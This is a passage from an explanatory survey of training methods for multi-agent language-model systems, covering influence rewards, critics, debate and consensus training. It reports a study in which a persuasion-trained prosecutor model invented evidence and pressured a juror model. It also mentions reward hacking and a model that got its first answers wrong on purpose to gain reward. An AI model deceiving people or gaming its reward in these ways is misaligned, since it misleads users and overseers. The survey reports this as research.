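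Their remedy removes the division and adds a reward for influence. To measure a message's influence, they hide it and check how much the probability of the next message changes. If the next message has probability 0.6 with the earlier one visible and 0.2 with it hidden, the influence is log(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1. They average this over similar messages from other conversations, so that the estimate depends less on one choice of words. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would reward messages for having no effect. This is presumably a slip in the notation.)

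A third reward term applies to restarts, in which the calculating agent discards its earlier work and begins again. If the final answer is right, the agent earns +1 when hiding the old work makes that answer more likely and −1 when hiding it makes the answer less likely.

The full method improved on both ReMA and a single agent trained with GRPO. These are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

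| Model | Single agent, GRPO | ReMA | With influence and restart rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

On the larger model, the single agent was still slightly ahead on MATH500 and GSM8K. Some of the other leads are also small in absolute terms. On AIME 2024, for example, the 7B pair solved one more problem than the single agent. Two agents also take several turns to produce one answer, so these comparisons don't show that two agents are a better use of the same computation.

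Removing the influence reward lowered the 7B pair's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 52.3 to 45.3 percent, so the reward seems to keep both agents contributing. But it measures only whether a message changed what came next, so a mistake that the partner follows counts as much as a correct step. Only the separate reward for the final answer distinguishes them.

### Rewarding the agent that listens

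Persuasion helps a group only if listeners accept the right arguments, but rewarding listeners for correct verdicts can easily teach them to accept everything. *PROVE* (2026) analyzes an agent that must accept or reject a peer's work without evidence of its quality. A correct verdict earns 10. If the peer is right with probability p, accepting earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so always accepting earns more whenever p is above one half. The base model in the paper's experiments solves 86 to 87 percent of its tasks. At 86 percent, accepting everything earns an average of 8.6 per task, compared with 1.4 for rejecting everything.

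A penalty for accepting wrong work helps less than we might expect. Suppose each wrong acceptance also costs λ. Accepting still pays if

10p − λ(1 − p) > 10(1 − p)

With p = 0.86, this holds until λ exceeds about 51, five times the reward for a correct verdict. *PROVE* notes that the right penalty also changes with the task and during training, and that with a large penalty, rare failures cause most of the variation in reward. Even without training, the agents drifted towards blind acceptance during the game as they privately reflected on the feedback they had received.

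Another option is to reward changes in the listener's answer. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent reads one selected peer's response and revises its own, and the reward is half the sum of the improvement in its score and the new score. On a question with a right or wrong answer, going from wrong to right earns 1, staying right earns 0.5, staying wrong earns 0, and going from right to wrong earns −0.5. The reward includes the new score because rewarding improvement alone would give nothing to an agent that kept a correct answer.

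*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) uses a similar scheme to decide which messages an agent should see. Passing on a message earns a reward of 2a if it corrects the reader and a penalty of 2a if it misleads the reader, where a is larger in later rounds. If the reader is already right, withholding the message earns a. If the reader is wrong and stays wrong, each decision earns a penalty of a/(N − 1), where N is the number of agents. With five agents and a = 1, three useless messages followed by one that works earn −0.75 + 2 = 1.25, so there is still an incentive to keep trying. The scheme protects a correct agent by keeping bad arguments away from it, but doesn't teach the agent to recognise them.

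*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduces persuasion-balanced training, a method meant to teach models to do both. It uses preference optimization, which raises the probability of a better reply relative to a worse one. Preference optimization is closely related to reinforcement learning, but it learns from a fixed collection of replies instead of sampling new ones during training.

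1. Two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, the trainer generates alternative replies, so the conversation branches into a tree.
2. Each reply scores 1 if its own answer is right, plus the scores of all the replies that follow from it.
3. The trainer pairs alternative replies to the same message that give different answers, and marks the higher-scoring one as better.
4. The final collection contains equal numbers of pairs that reward holding firm and pairs that reward giving way.

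In the concert discussion, A might answer C with "38.4 plus 20 percent is only 46.08", without restating its own answer. If two right answers follow, this reply scores 0 + 2 = 2. If A instead writes "You're right, 38.4" and two wrong answers follow, that reply scores 0. The challenge scores higher, although neither reply states the right answer.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained models on only one half of the collection. Their test gave each model equal numbers of conversations in which it should keep a right answer and in which it should accept a correction. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

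| Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion made it almost impossible to correct and didn't even protect its right answers. In some runs, the model began refusing to answer questions. Balanced training made it better at both resisting persuasion and accepting correction. When a user merely wrote that they didn't think so and asked whether the model was sure, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 40.1 percent, while the balanced model's went from 73.2 to 73.4 percent.

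When the 70B model discussed trivia with an 8B model, the team's accuracy depended on which model went first. Both began by answering independently, and the model that went first was also the first to read the other's answer. When the 70B model went first, the 8B model often persuaded it to abandon a correct answer. Changing the order shifted accuracy by 82 percent of the original gap between the two models. After balanced training of the 70B model, this fell to 18 percent, and the team's average accuracy rose from 71.7 to about 74 percent.

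The same pattern appeared on StrategyQA, a test of everyday reasoning that the training had not covered. The untrained pair averaged 78.5 percent when the weaker model went first and 73.2 percent when the stronger one did. After balanced training, the averages were 77.7 and 78.5 percent, respectively. Training made up for the worse order but didn't improve on the better one.

The trained model seems to choose between its own answer and the alternative by comparing their plausibility. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96 percent accuracy whether an 8B version would switch, almost entirely from the probabilities the model gave to each answer. How confident each message sounded made no significant difference. This is a good defence against bluster, but the model may still reject a sound argument for an answer to which it gives a low probability.

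### What else a reward for influence can teach

A speaker can change a listener's mind with a good argument, an invented fact or pressure, and a reward for the change alone doesn't distinguish them. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, measured what happens when it is the only incentive. They used historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three messages. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, which made inventions easier to identify. Apart from a small bonus for format, the reward was

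final belief in conviction − initial belief in conviction

Training made the prosecutor more persuasive but less truthful. Against a stubborn juror whose belief started at 0.1, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model, close to the maximum of 0.9. But the number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The prosecutor also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror directly, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Models trained on the trials also invented more claims in roles outside their training, such as a house seller or a nutritionist.

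The model didn't always recognise its inventions. In the trial of a man who had killed another during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, one false claim was "No one reported seeing a phantom on the night of January 3rd". Wei and colleagues asked the model whether claims like this were accurate. Later versions were worse at spotting the same false claims, and worse still when asked in the middle of the prosecutor's speech. Some of the inventions were therefore mistakes that the reward had encouraged rather than deliberate deception.

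Extra training made the models almost perfect at identifying invented claims, but they still used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Instructions listing the acceptable and unacceptable strategies helped at first, but the effect faded as training on the juror's belief continued.

Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy that another model detected in a game. A prosecutor who gains 0.86 with three such strategies earns 0.86 − 0.9 = −0.04, while one who gains 0.4 honestly earns 0.4. Over 200 training steps, this cut the number of misaligned strategies per game by more than half, but belief shifts improved by only about 27 percent. The best compromise combined the penalty with a starting set of honest examples written by a stronger model. Misaligned strategies then fell by 72 percent and belief shifts rose by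 31 percent in the 4B model, compared with 61 and 49 percent in the 8B model.

Pressure tactics fell more than distortions of fact, possibly because the penalty counts kinds of strategy. A prosecutor that has invented one claim can therefore invent five more without increasing its penalty.

Honest persuasion can also be effective. In the Old Bailey games, logical argument was associated with larger shifts in belief too. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a 3B Llama model to persuade an 8B one and found that it learned to write more informative and better calibrated messages. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewarded the persuader during the conversation by probing the listener's changing belief. This worked better than rewarding only the final outcome, and the persuader learned to find out what the listener thought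 before arguing. Doing the same would help an agent find a peer's mistakes or weak spots.

MAPoRL is safer than the Old Bailey reward in one respect, because its verifier scores whether the listeners' answers are right. An agent gains nothing by persuading its peers of the wrong answer, 38.4. But it could still gain by falsely telling them that the organisers had confirmed the right answer, 40. The reward would then reinforce the false claim along with the right answer, and the same habit would make the agent more convincing when it is wrong.

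*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses games with hidden roles, and rewards agents separately for inferring the roles and for changing other players' beliefs or decisions. With a single reward for influence, an agent that changed the outcome of a vote without knowing anyone's role could score as well as one that had inferred the roles.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards the content of messages more directly. Each agent starts with its own briefing and is rewarded for sharing useful information, for requesting it, and for its private answer. Because one message may contain a useful fact, a repetition and a question, each part gets its own credit. At every turn, the trainer scores several candidate messages and picks one at random to continue the discussion. Early in training,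 too few candidates contained useful questions for this method to work, so the trainer added a few written examples when a question was the best available move.

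## How can a critic be rewarded for finding errors that others missed?

When a team shares one reward for its final answer, a critic that repeats a correct answer earns as much as one that corrects a wrong answer. Suppose a solver and a critic attempt the concert question eight times. In four runs, the solver gets the right answer, 40, and the critic accepts it. In the other four, the solver is wrong, and the critic corrects one answer and accepts three. Five of the eight final answers are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO gives both agents an advantage of +0.77 in those five runs and −1.29 in the other three.

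| What the critic does | Runs | Advantage from the shared reward | Final score minus solver's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a right answer | 4 | +0.77 | 0 |
| Repairs a wrong answer | 1 | +0.77 | +1 |
| Accepts a wrong answer | 3 | −1.29 | 0 |

Most of the critic's credit here depends on whether the solver happened to succeed. Over enough runs, critiques that lead to repairs still earn more credit on average, but the noise slows learning. The last column removes the solver's part by taking a difference. SCoRe multiplies the same difference to get its bonus, but applies it to two attempts instead of two agents.

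### Subtracting what the others got right

Pulici and colleagues build a similar subtraction into MADA-RL. Three generators answer a question separately, then three critics each read all three answers and write a new one. All six agents start from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Each agent has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can change while the original model stays fixed. The generators train first, on 7,500 problems each. Pulici and colleagues then record how often the generators solve each problem, and train the critics with

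advantage = 2 × (c − g) + length term

Here c is 1 if the critic's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and g is the fraction of generators that were right. Without the length term, the advantages are:

| Generators right | Correct critic | Wrong critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | +2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 of 3 | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| 2 of 3 | +0.67 | −1.33 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

The length term compares responses to the same prompt. Among correct responses, it ranges from +0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. For wrong responses, it can only penalize length. So when all three generators are right, a correct critic can earn a positive advantage only by being brief.

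The table seems to give the critic a stronger incentive to be right when the generators have failed. But the gap between a correct and a wrong critic is 2 in every row. The generators' answers are part of the critic's prompt, so g is the same whatever the critic writes. Subtracting the same number from the reward of every possible response to a prompt doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of those responses must sum to 1 and training can't raise them all at once. The subtraction mainly affects how noisy the updates are. (GRPO's clipping and its averaging over response length make this slightly inexact.)

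Ordinary GRPO also compares a critic's responses with others to the same prompt. If all the generators failed and only one of four critic responses is right, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, while MADA-RL gives +2 and 0. We should therefore expect only a small benefit from MADA-RL's advantage, and the experiment is consistent with that. With critics trained using GRPO's usual advantage, the team scored 41.1 percent, 0.8 points below MADA-RL, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

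### Did the critics learn to correct errors?

MADA-RL as a whole raised the team's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 41.9 percent, from 39.9 percent with untrained copies of the base model in all six roles. The trained generators working alone scored 36.7 percent, against 36.1 percent for the base model, so training helped the team more than it helped a single agent.

Pulici and colleagues also measured how often the critics corrected the generators' consensus. They compared MADA-RL with the base model and eight other retrained versions of it, each of which played all six roles. "LoRA" marks versions they retrained with adapters.

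| Model | One agent alone | After critics | Critic improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.1% | 39.9% | 18.5% |
| STILL-3 | 39.5% | 43.1% | 17.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 39.3% | 44.3% | 16.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 35.9% | 40.4% | 18.2% |
| Open-RS2 | 35.3% | 39.4% | 19.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 36.2% | 40.4% | 18.1% |
| Tina | 35.2% | 39.8% | 18.6% |
| DeepScaleR-LoRA | 36.9% | 40.5% | 18.3% |
| STILL-3-LoRA | 36.3% | 41.3% | 18.8% |
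| MADA-RL | 36.7% | 41.9% | 19.6% |

MADA-RL has the highest improvement rate, but Open-RS2, which was not trained as a critic, is within 0.3 points of it, and Pulici and colleagues give no error margins for these rates. A low rate can also reflect good generators. DeepScaleR has the lowest rate but the most accurate team, partly because its generators leave fewer mistakes to correct.

The rate also does not count the right answers that critics spoil, and there seem to be many. If the generators' consensus is about as accurate as a single generator, the base model's critics raised accuracy by only 3.8 points despite repairing 18.5 percent of the answers, so they must have spoiled nearly 15 percent. The same rough calculation gives about 14 percent for MADA-RL. Its critics would then be slightly better than the base model's at both repairing wrong answers and preserving right ones.

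A critic that reads three answers can gain accuracy just by adopting the most common one, and the untrained critics already account for 3.8 points of improvement. MADA-RL uses six responses and about 33,800 tokens per question, and Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether a vote or a strong single model would do better with the same compute.

### Trying several critiques of the same answer

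Another way to measure what a critique contributes is to keep the flawed answer fixed, try different critiques and see what the solver does next. Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *ACC-Collab*, used this idea to train an actor, which answers the question, and a critic, which advises it. They score any message in the conversation by

r = probability that the actor's final answer will be right, given the conversation so far

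They estimate r by running one more round several times from that point and counting the correct answers.

A weak team may rarely produce a good critique to learn from. Estornell and colleagues therefore generate two extra versions of each message, one with the correct answer in the prompt and one with a wrong answer, and compare each with the message the agent wrote unaided. Suppose the actor has answered 38.4 to the concert question. Two of ten continuations reach the correct answer, 40, after the critic's unaided message, and seven of ten do after the message written with the correct answer in the prompt. If this gain of 0.5 exceeds a chosen threshold, the pair becomes a training example in which the second message is preferred. The critic trains on its pairs first, and the actor then trains to respond to the improved critic. One such cycle was enough in practice, and the resulting team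 outperformed earlier multi-agent methods on a range of benchmarks.

The hint carries a risk because a critic that has seen the answer could score well just by revealing it, and it won't have the answer at test time.

Yuan and Xie (2025), in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, avoid hints at this stage. Their method, DPSDP, first fine-tunes an actor and a critic on feedback and corrections from a larger model. It then works as follows:

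1. The actor answers a question, the critic comments, and the actor revises its answer.
2. At each of these three points, the agent whose turn it is writes eight alternatives.
3. An answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A critique's score depends on whether the actor's next answer is right.
4. The trainer pairs a successful alternative with an unsuccessful one from the same point.
5. Each agent trains on its own pairs by preference optimization.

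If the first answer is right and stays right after every critique, all eight critiques get the same score, so the critic learns nothing from that question. This addresses the problem of the shared reward because the critic gets no credit just for accompanying a correct answer.

The quantity that training minimises in step 5 is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻))])

a⁺ is the better critique and a⁻ the worse one. π₀ is a critique's probability before this training, and π is its probability now. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in probability. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If the better critique becomes twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the bracketed expression equals log 4. With β = 1, the loss is then −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

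### How much do the critiques add to a vote?

DPSDP's headline result on MATH500 with Ministral-8B is a rise in accuracy from 58.2 percent for one answer to 63.2 percent for a vote over five (the first answer and four revisions). Yuan and Xie also tested a vote over five independent answers from the same trained actor.

| Test and model | First answer | Vote, five independent answers | Vote, first answer and four revisions |
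|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Ministral-8B | 58.2% | 59.2% | 63.2% |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K, Ministral-8B | 87.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.4% |

On MATH500, revision beats independent answers by 4.0 points with Ministral and 3.2 with Llama, but on GSM8K the difference is only 0.2 points with either model. The MATH500 lead needs some discounting because the team writes nine responses (an initial answer, four critiques and four revisions), while the independent vote uses five. Yuan and Xie also count a vote as correct only if at least three of the five answers are right. This rule may put independent answers at a disadvantage, because an ordinary vote can succeed with two right answers if the wrong ones all differ, and independent answers probably differ more often than successive revisions.

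The changes at each turn are better evidence. Ministral's first revision changed 7.8 percent of the answers from wrong to right and 4.0 percent from right to wrong, raising accuracy to 62.0 percent with only three responses. The next three revisions added 1.2 points in total, bringing the fifth answer to 63.2 percent. The vote also scored 63.2 percent, so it was no more accurate than the fifth answer alone. Six further revisions lost the 1.2 points.

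On the same benchmark, SCoRe's single model corrected 5.8 percent of all answers and changed 1.4 percent from right to wrong. The comparison is loose because the base models differ, but a separate critic doesn't guarantee a better balance between corrections and new errors.

One of the transcripts shows why a second critique can help. The problem gives a complex number z with z⁵ = 1 and z ≠ 1, and asks for z + 1/z + z² + 1/z². The actor answered 0. The critic at first accepted this and asked only for more detail. After the actor wrote out the steps, the critic noticed that all five fifth roots of 1 add up to 0, so the four other than 1 add up to −1. The actor then gave the correct answer, −1.

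Detailed criticism like this helped the vote only slightly on MATH500 and not at all on GSM8K. Yuan and Xie trained another version in which the critic only estimates whether the answer is right, and the actor receives one of two stock messages. The vote in this version scored 62.0 percent on MATH500, 1.2 points lower than with detailed criticism, and 90.4 percent on GSM8K, 1.3 points higher. Yuan and Xie suspect that the critic that writes comments overanalyses easy problems. With detailed comments, at least one of the team's five answers was right on 70.0 percent of MATH500 problems, compared with 64.2 percent with stock messages, so the comments seem to lead the actor to try more approaches.

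A single model trained for both roles scored 59.6 percent on MATH500, compared with 63.2 percent for the pair of models. On GSM8K the single model scored higher, with 90.4 percent against 89.1. It was also correct more often before any criticism, 89.9 percent against 87.8, so learning to criticise may have helped it avoid mistakes in its first answers.

### When one agent leaves the work to the other

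These methods can't help much if the second agent stops contributing, as happened in ReMA, where one agent plans and the other calculates. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the task was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The second agent returned a blank, then copied 2,520 as the final answer. In the repaired system, Dr. MAMR, the planner prompted the second agent to identify the repeated letters. The second agent found both pairs and calculated the correct answer, 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

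ReMA divides credit by the number of turns, which favoured successful conversations with blank or copied replies because they were shorter than others during the first 20 training steps. As training continued, the calculating agent's influence on the next message fell almost to zero. Reward collapsed after about 150 steps for the 7-billion-parameter pair and after about 20 for a 3-billion-parameter pair.

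Dr. MAMR removes the division and gives each message its own advantage:

message advantage = outcome + 0.1 × influence + 0.1 × restart

All three terms are on a normalised scale, and the small weights limit the credit for influential mistakes. If a run has an outcome advantage of −1, one of its messages has an influence of +2, and the restart term is zero, that message still gets a total advantage of −0.8. A wrong message can't earn a positive advantage through influence unless the influence is extreme.

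The restart term rewards discarding work that made a right answer less likely. If the final answer is wrong, a restart instead earns +1 when hiding the old work makes that answer less likely. The size of the change in probability doesn't matter, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.90.

The base model rarely restarts by itself, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on example solutions in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart. Their published example of a restart is less persuasive, because the agent used the restart as intended but had no mistake to recover from. It had to find where two parabolas cross a circle. It found all four points, restarted, listed the same four points and reached the correct area.

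The average gain over a single agent trained with GRPO grew with model size, from 2.4 points with 3 billion parameters to 4.4 with 14 billion. Removing one component at a time from the 7-billion-parameter pair gave these results, where Gaokao is a set of Chinese university entrance questions in English:

| Training | AMC 2023 | Gaokao | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 55.0% | 64.6% | 48.6% |
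| Dr. MAMR | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| With the division by turns | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| Without the influence reward | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% |
| Without the restart reward | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

Without the influence reward, the pair does worse than one agent on all three tests. The restart reward contributes less. Its five-point effect on the AMC test amounts to two problems, since the test has only 40. Zhang and colleagues also tried training ReMA with additional scores from a separate model that grades each turn. The run collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking.

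### Credit for individual tokens

A critique often identifies the exact step that went wrong, but a single reward for the response can't pass that information on. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation*, use later messages to decide which tokens deserve credit. In their method, OPSD4MAS, an outside model reads up to four responses that came after the one in training and extracts short facts from them, such as corrections and warnings. The model in training then scores its own response twice, once with the selected facts in the prompt and once without them:

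token credit = log(probability with the facts / probability without them)

Suppose an agent began the concert question by subtracting 20 percent from 48, and a peer later pointed out that 38.4 plus 20 percent is 46.08, not 48. With that fact in the prompt, the probability of the word "subtract" might fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The word's credit would then be log(0.2/0.6) ≈ −1.1. A phrase whose probability doesn't change gets zero credit. OPSD4MAS adds this token credit to the usual GRPO update, with a weight that shrinks during training. At test time the agents receive no extracted facts.

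*MAS-OPD* (2026) describes another kind of token-level credit, meant to keep agents specialised. The method evaluates the same token under the agent's own role and under a different role, and bases the credit on the difference.

Peers' messages contain mistakes, so OPSD4MAS filters the facts twice. The first filter compares different attempts at the same question:

association = sum of (A × r) / sum of (|A| × |r|)

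A is an attempt's advantage, and r is +1 if the attempt followed the fact, −1 if it contradicted the fact and 0 if the fact was irrelevant. Suppose two correct attempts, each with A = +1, followed a fact. If a wrong attempt with A = −1 contradicted it, the association is 3/3 = 1. If the wrong attempt also followed it, the association drops to 1/3.

False claims can also get a perfect association score of 1. One such claim, made in a later message, was a formula that makes the first term of a sequence −7/13, when the first three terms were all 1. The second filter removes one fact at a time and measures how the token probabilities change. A fact passes if it mostly makes a response with a positive GRPO advantage more likely, or one with a negative advantage less likely. The false formula mostly did the opposite, so the filter rejected it. A useful correction in another problem, that 13 × 163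 is 2,119 and not 2,123, passed both filters.

The second filter made almost all the difference. These are average scores on AMC 2023 and two years of AIME, with agents based on Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 49.6% |
| GRPO and unprocessed later messages | 33.2% |
| GRPO and unfiltered facts | 42.6% |
| GRPO and facts that pass the first filter | 43.0% |
| GRPO and facts that pass both filters | 64.9% |

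Using peers' messages without both filters was worse than ignoring them. With both filters, accuracy averaged 64.3 percent over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.5 percent under GRPO. The average was 58.3 percent when the outside model could read two later responses instead of four.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the facts themselves were useful. They inserted the selected facts into saved conversations and had the solver write its final answer again, without further training. With the best filter setting, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 6.1 points. Using the same number of facts from other questions, with about the same length, gave results 2.9 to 8.1 points lower than using the matching facts, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

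The outside model may have added some of its own knowledge when it extracted corrections, and the comparisons with GRPO didn't include that help. The only single-agent baseline was the untrained model, which averaged 42.2 percent on the six benchmarks. An untrained pair averaged 43.2 percent, so most of the improvement came from training, and a single model trained on the same problems might have improved by much of the same amount.

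## Can a model learn to debate by arguing with its own answers?

A single model can supply both sides of a debate. If it answers the concert question eight times, some responses may reach the correct 40 and others 38.4, and the model can practise choosing between them. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu and colleagues turn this into a training method called Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL):

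1. The model answers a question eight times. A program scores each final answer as right or wrong. As in DAPO, the trainer skips questions on which all eight responses score the same.
2. The trainer picks two of the eight responses and puts them in a new prompt. One appears as the model's own earlier answer and the other as the work of another agent.
3. The prompt tells the model to list the conflicts, point out specific errors, and then switch or defend its answer. The model writes eight new responses (four for the smallest model).
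4. The program scores the new responses in the same way.
5. The update uses both sets of responses, but the trainer compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

If the eight first responses give 38.4 five times, 40 twice and 60 once, the trainer might pair a response that gives 38.4 with one that gives 40. The first responses get no reward from the second round, so the model can't increase its reward by getting them wrong, which the vision-language model of Ding and colleagues did.

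Liu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the pair. Random pairing takes any two responses. In the example, 17 of the 28 possible pairs disagree and the other 11 agree. Agreeing pairs can teach a model to confirm an answer instead of revising it every time. Frequency-based pairing takes one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common, so the two always conflict, but both can be wrong. If 38.4 appears four times, 60 three times and the correct answer, 40, only once, the model has to find 40 without seeing it in either response.

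Frequency-based pairing also shuffles the order of the two responses. The most common answer is usually more likely to be right, so a model that always saw it first could earn rewards just by picking the first answer. Because the first response is also labelled as the model's own, a fixed order would teach the model to defend its previous answers, and Batra and colleagues found that models already favour text labelled as their own.

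### Results against ordinary training

The baseline is the same model trained with DAPO, without the debate prompts. The scores are averages over MATH500, AMC 2023 and two years of AIME. The debates have five agents and one round of revision before the vote.

| Model and training | One answer | Vote over 5 | Debate among 5 | Vote over 32 (4 on MATH500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, DAPO | 30.8% | 32.8% | 33.6% | 36.2% |
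| SDRL, random pairs | 32.0% | 33.6% | 35.8% | 37.5% |
| SDRL, commonest answers | 32.3% | 34.1% | 35.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | 51.1% | 52.8% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| SDRL, random pairs | 50.6% | 53.7% | 55.6% | 58.2% |
| SDRL, commonest answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 52.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| SDRL, random pairs | 54.8% | 56.4% | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| SDRL, commonest answers | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.6% | 65.0% |

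Pairing the most common answers worked best on the two larger models. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it raised debate accuracy from 53.6 to 61.6 percent. Better first answers account for 2.5 of those 8 points, since the accuracy of a vote on them rose from 54.2 to 56.7 percent. The other 5.5 come from the discussion, which lowered the DAPO model's accuracy by 0.6 points and raised the SDRL model's by 4.9.

The average gives every test equal weight, although MATH500 has five times as many problems as the other three tests combined. On MATH500, debate improved the 8B model's vote by 0.2 points, or one problem. Nearly all of the benefit came from six or seven of the 100 AMC and AIME problems.

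Debate still lowered the 4B model's score on MATH500, from 87.0 to 85.9 percent with frequency-based pairing and from 88.8 to 86.6 with random pairing. The DAPO model lost 3.8 points. In one failure, the agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k). The answer is 2k + 2, but one agent went on to name the coefficient of k, unasked, and answered 2. More agents adopted this answer after reading it. Wrong first responses in this case study averaged about 7,100 tokens and right ones about 2,200. Liu and colleagues suspect that long mistakes crowd out short correct solutions in the text that the agents share.

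Across all four tests, the 4B model did get better at revising its answers. After one round of debate, agents trained with SDRL had corrected 9.4 percent of answers and changed 2.2 percent from right to wrong, compared with 5.3 and 3.3 percent for agents trained with DAPO. This is the kind of improvement needed under the theory of critique drift.

### Ten responses against five

A debate among five agents uses ten responses, so a vote over five answers is too weak a baseline. With 32 answers per problem (four on MATH500), voting with the same 8B model averaged 65.0 percent, 3.4 points more than the debate. This vote beat debate in every row of the table. On MATH500, the 8B model scored 88.4 percent by voting over four answers, compared with 88.2 percent for the ten-response debate.

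The missing control is a vote over ten answers from the SDRL model. We can roughly estimate that ten answers would bring the four-test average to about 60 percent, if accuracy on the AMC and AIME problems rises by the same amount each time the number of answers doubles. That is slightly less than the 61.6 percent from debate, but Liu and colleagues used different prompts and grading code for the two evaluations, and a gap that small could easily be noise.

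Training has a similar problem, because SDRL uses more responses than DAPO. On the larger models, each SDRL step generates 2,048 first responses, the same number as DAPO, plus up to 1,024 debate responses. Training on up to 50 percent more responses might by itself improve the model's answers.

To test whether the extra responses SDRL generates explain its gains, Liu and colleagues stopped training the 4B model after 125 steps, when it had generated fewer responses than DAPO does in 200. Debate accuracy was still higher than DAPO's, at 55.8 percent against 52.9, but the vote on the first answers scored 51.8 percent, a point below DAPO. So debate training seems to improve debates, but extra responses could explain some or all of the 4B model's gain when it works alone. There is no such check for the 8B model, whose single-answer accuracy improved from 52.7 to 56.3 percent. A DAPO run with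 50 percent more responses could test whether they explain that gain.

Some of what the models learned carried over to other settings. On four tests of common sense, medical knowledge and human preferences, debate lowered the DAPO model's average score by 1.2 points but raised the score of the SDRL model with frequency-based pairing by 0.2. The vote before debate also improved, from 71.9 to 73.6 percent. But with either training method, news summaries matched the reference summaries less closely after each round of debate. SDRL agents also worked well with partners that hadn't been trained to debate. Three SDRL agents debating with two DAPO agents scored 56.9 percent in mathematics, close to the 57.7 percent scored by five SDRL agents.

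### Consensus in place of an answer key

SDRL still needs a program that checks answers against the correct ones. Without one, a trainer can use agreement as the reward. The simplest method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which samples several answers from a model and rewards those that match the majority. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) describes Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), a method from Meta that takes the majority after a debate instead.

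Three copies of a model debate a question, revising their answers once. The trainer then sorts the final responses into those that agree with the majority and those that don't. It can train the model to imitate the majority responses, reward new responses that match the majority's answer, or use preference optimization to favour majority responses over minority ones. The training prompts include the other copies' responses, so the model also practises reading them.

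One recorded debate shows how this can go wrong. Sophia has driven 100 miles on 4 gallons of petrol, and the agents had to work out how far she can drive on a full 12-gallon tank. One agent correctly calculated 25 miles per gallon, and so 300 miles, but the other two answered 48, which became the consensus. If the trainer used this debate, it would treat the correct derivation as the bad example.

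Suppose the trainer now gives each new response a reward of 1 if its answer is 48 and 0 otherwise. The model generates eight responses, six with the answer 48 and two with the correct answer, 300, so the mean reward is 0.75. MACA's version of GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives each wrong response an advantage of +0.25 and each correct one −0.75. After the update, the model is less likely to answer 300, and the next debate is more likely to settle on 48.

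Training on consensus answers can still reinforce more correct answers than wrong ones if majorities are usually right. In debates on 742 problems, Samanta and colleagues found that 68.0 percent of majority responses were correct, compared with 28.1 percent of minority responses. After training, all three agents answered 300 to Sophia's problem.

### What MACA's gains consist of

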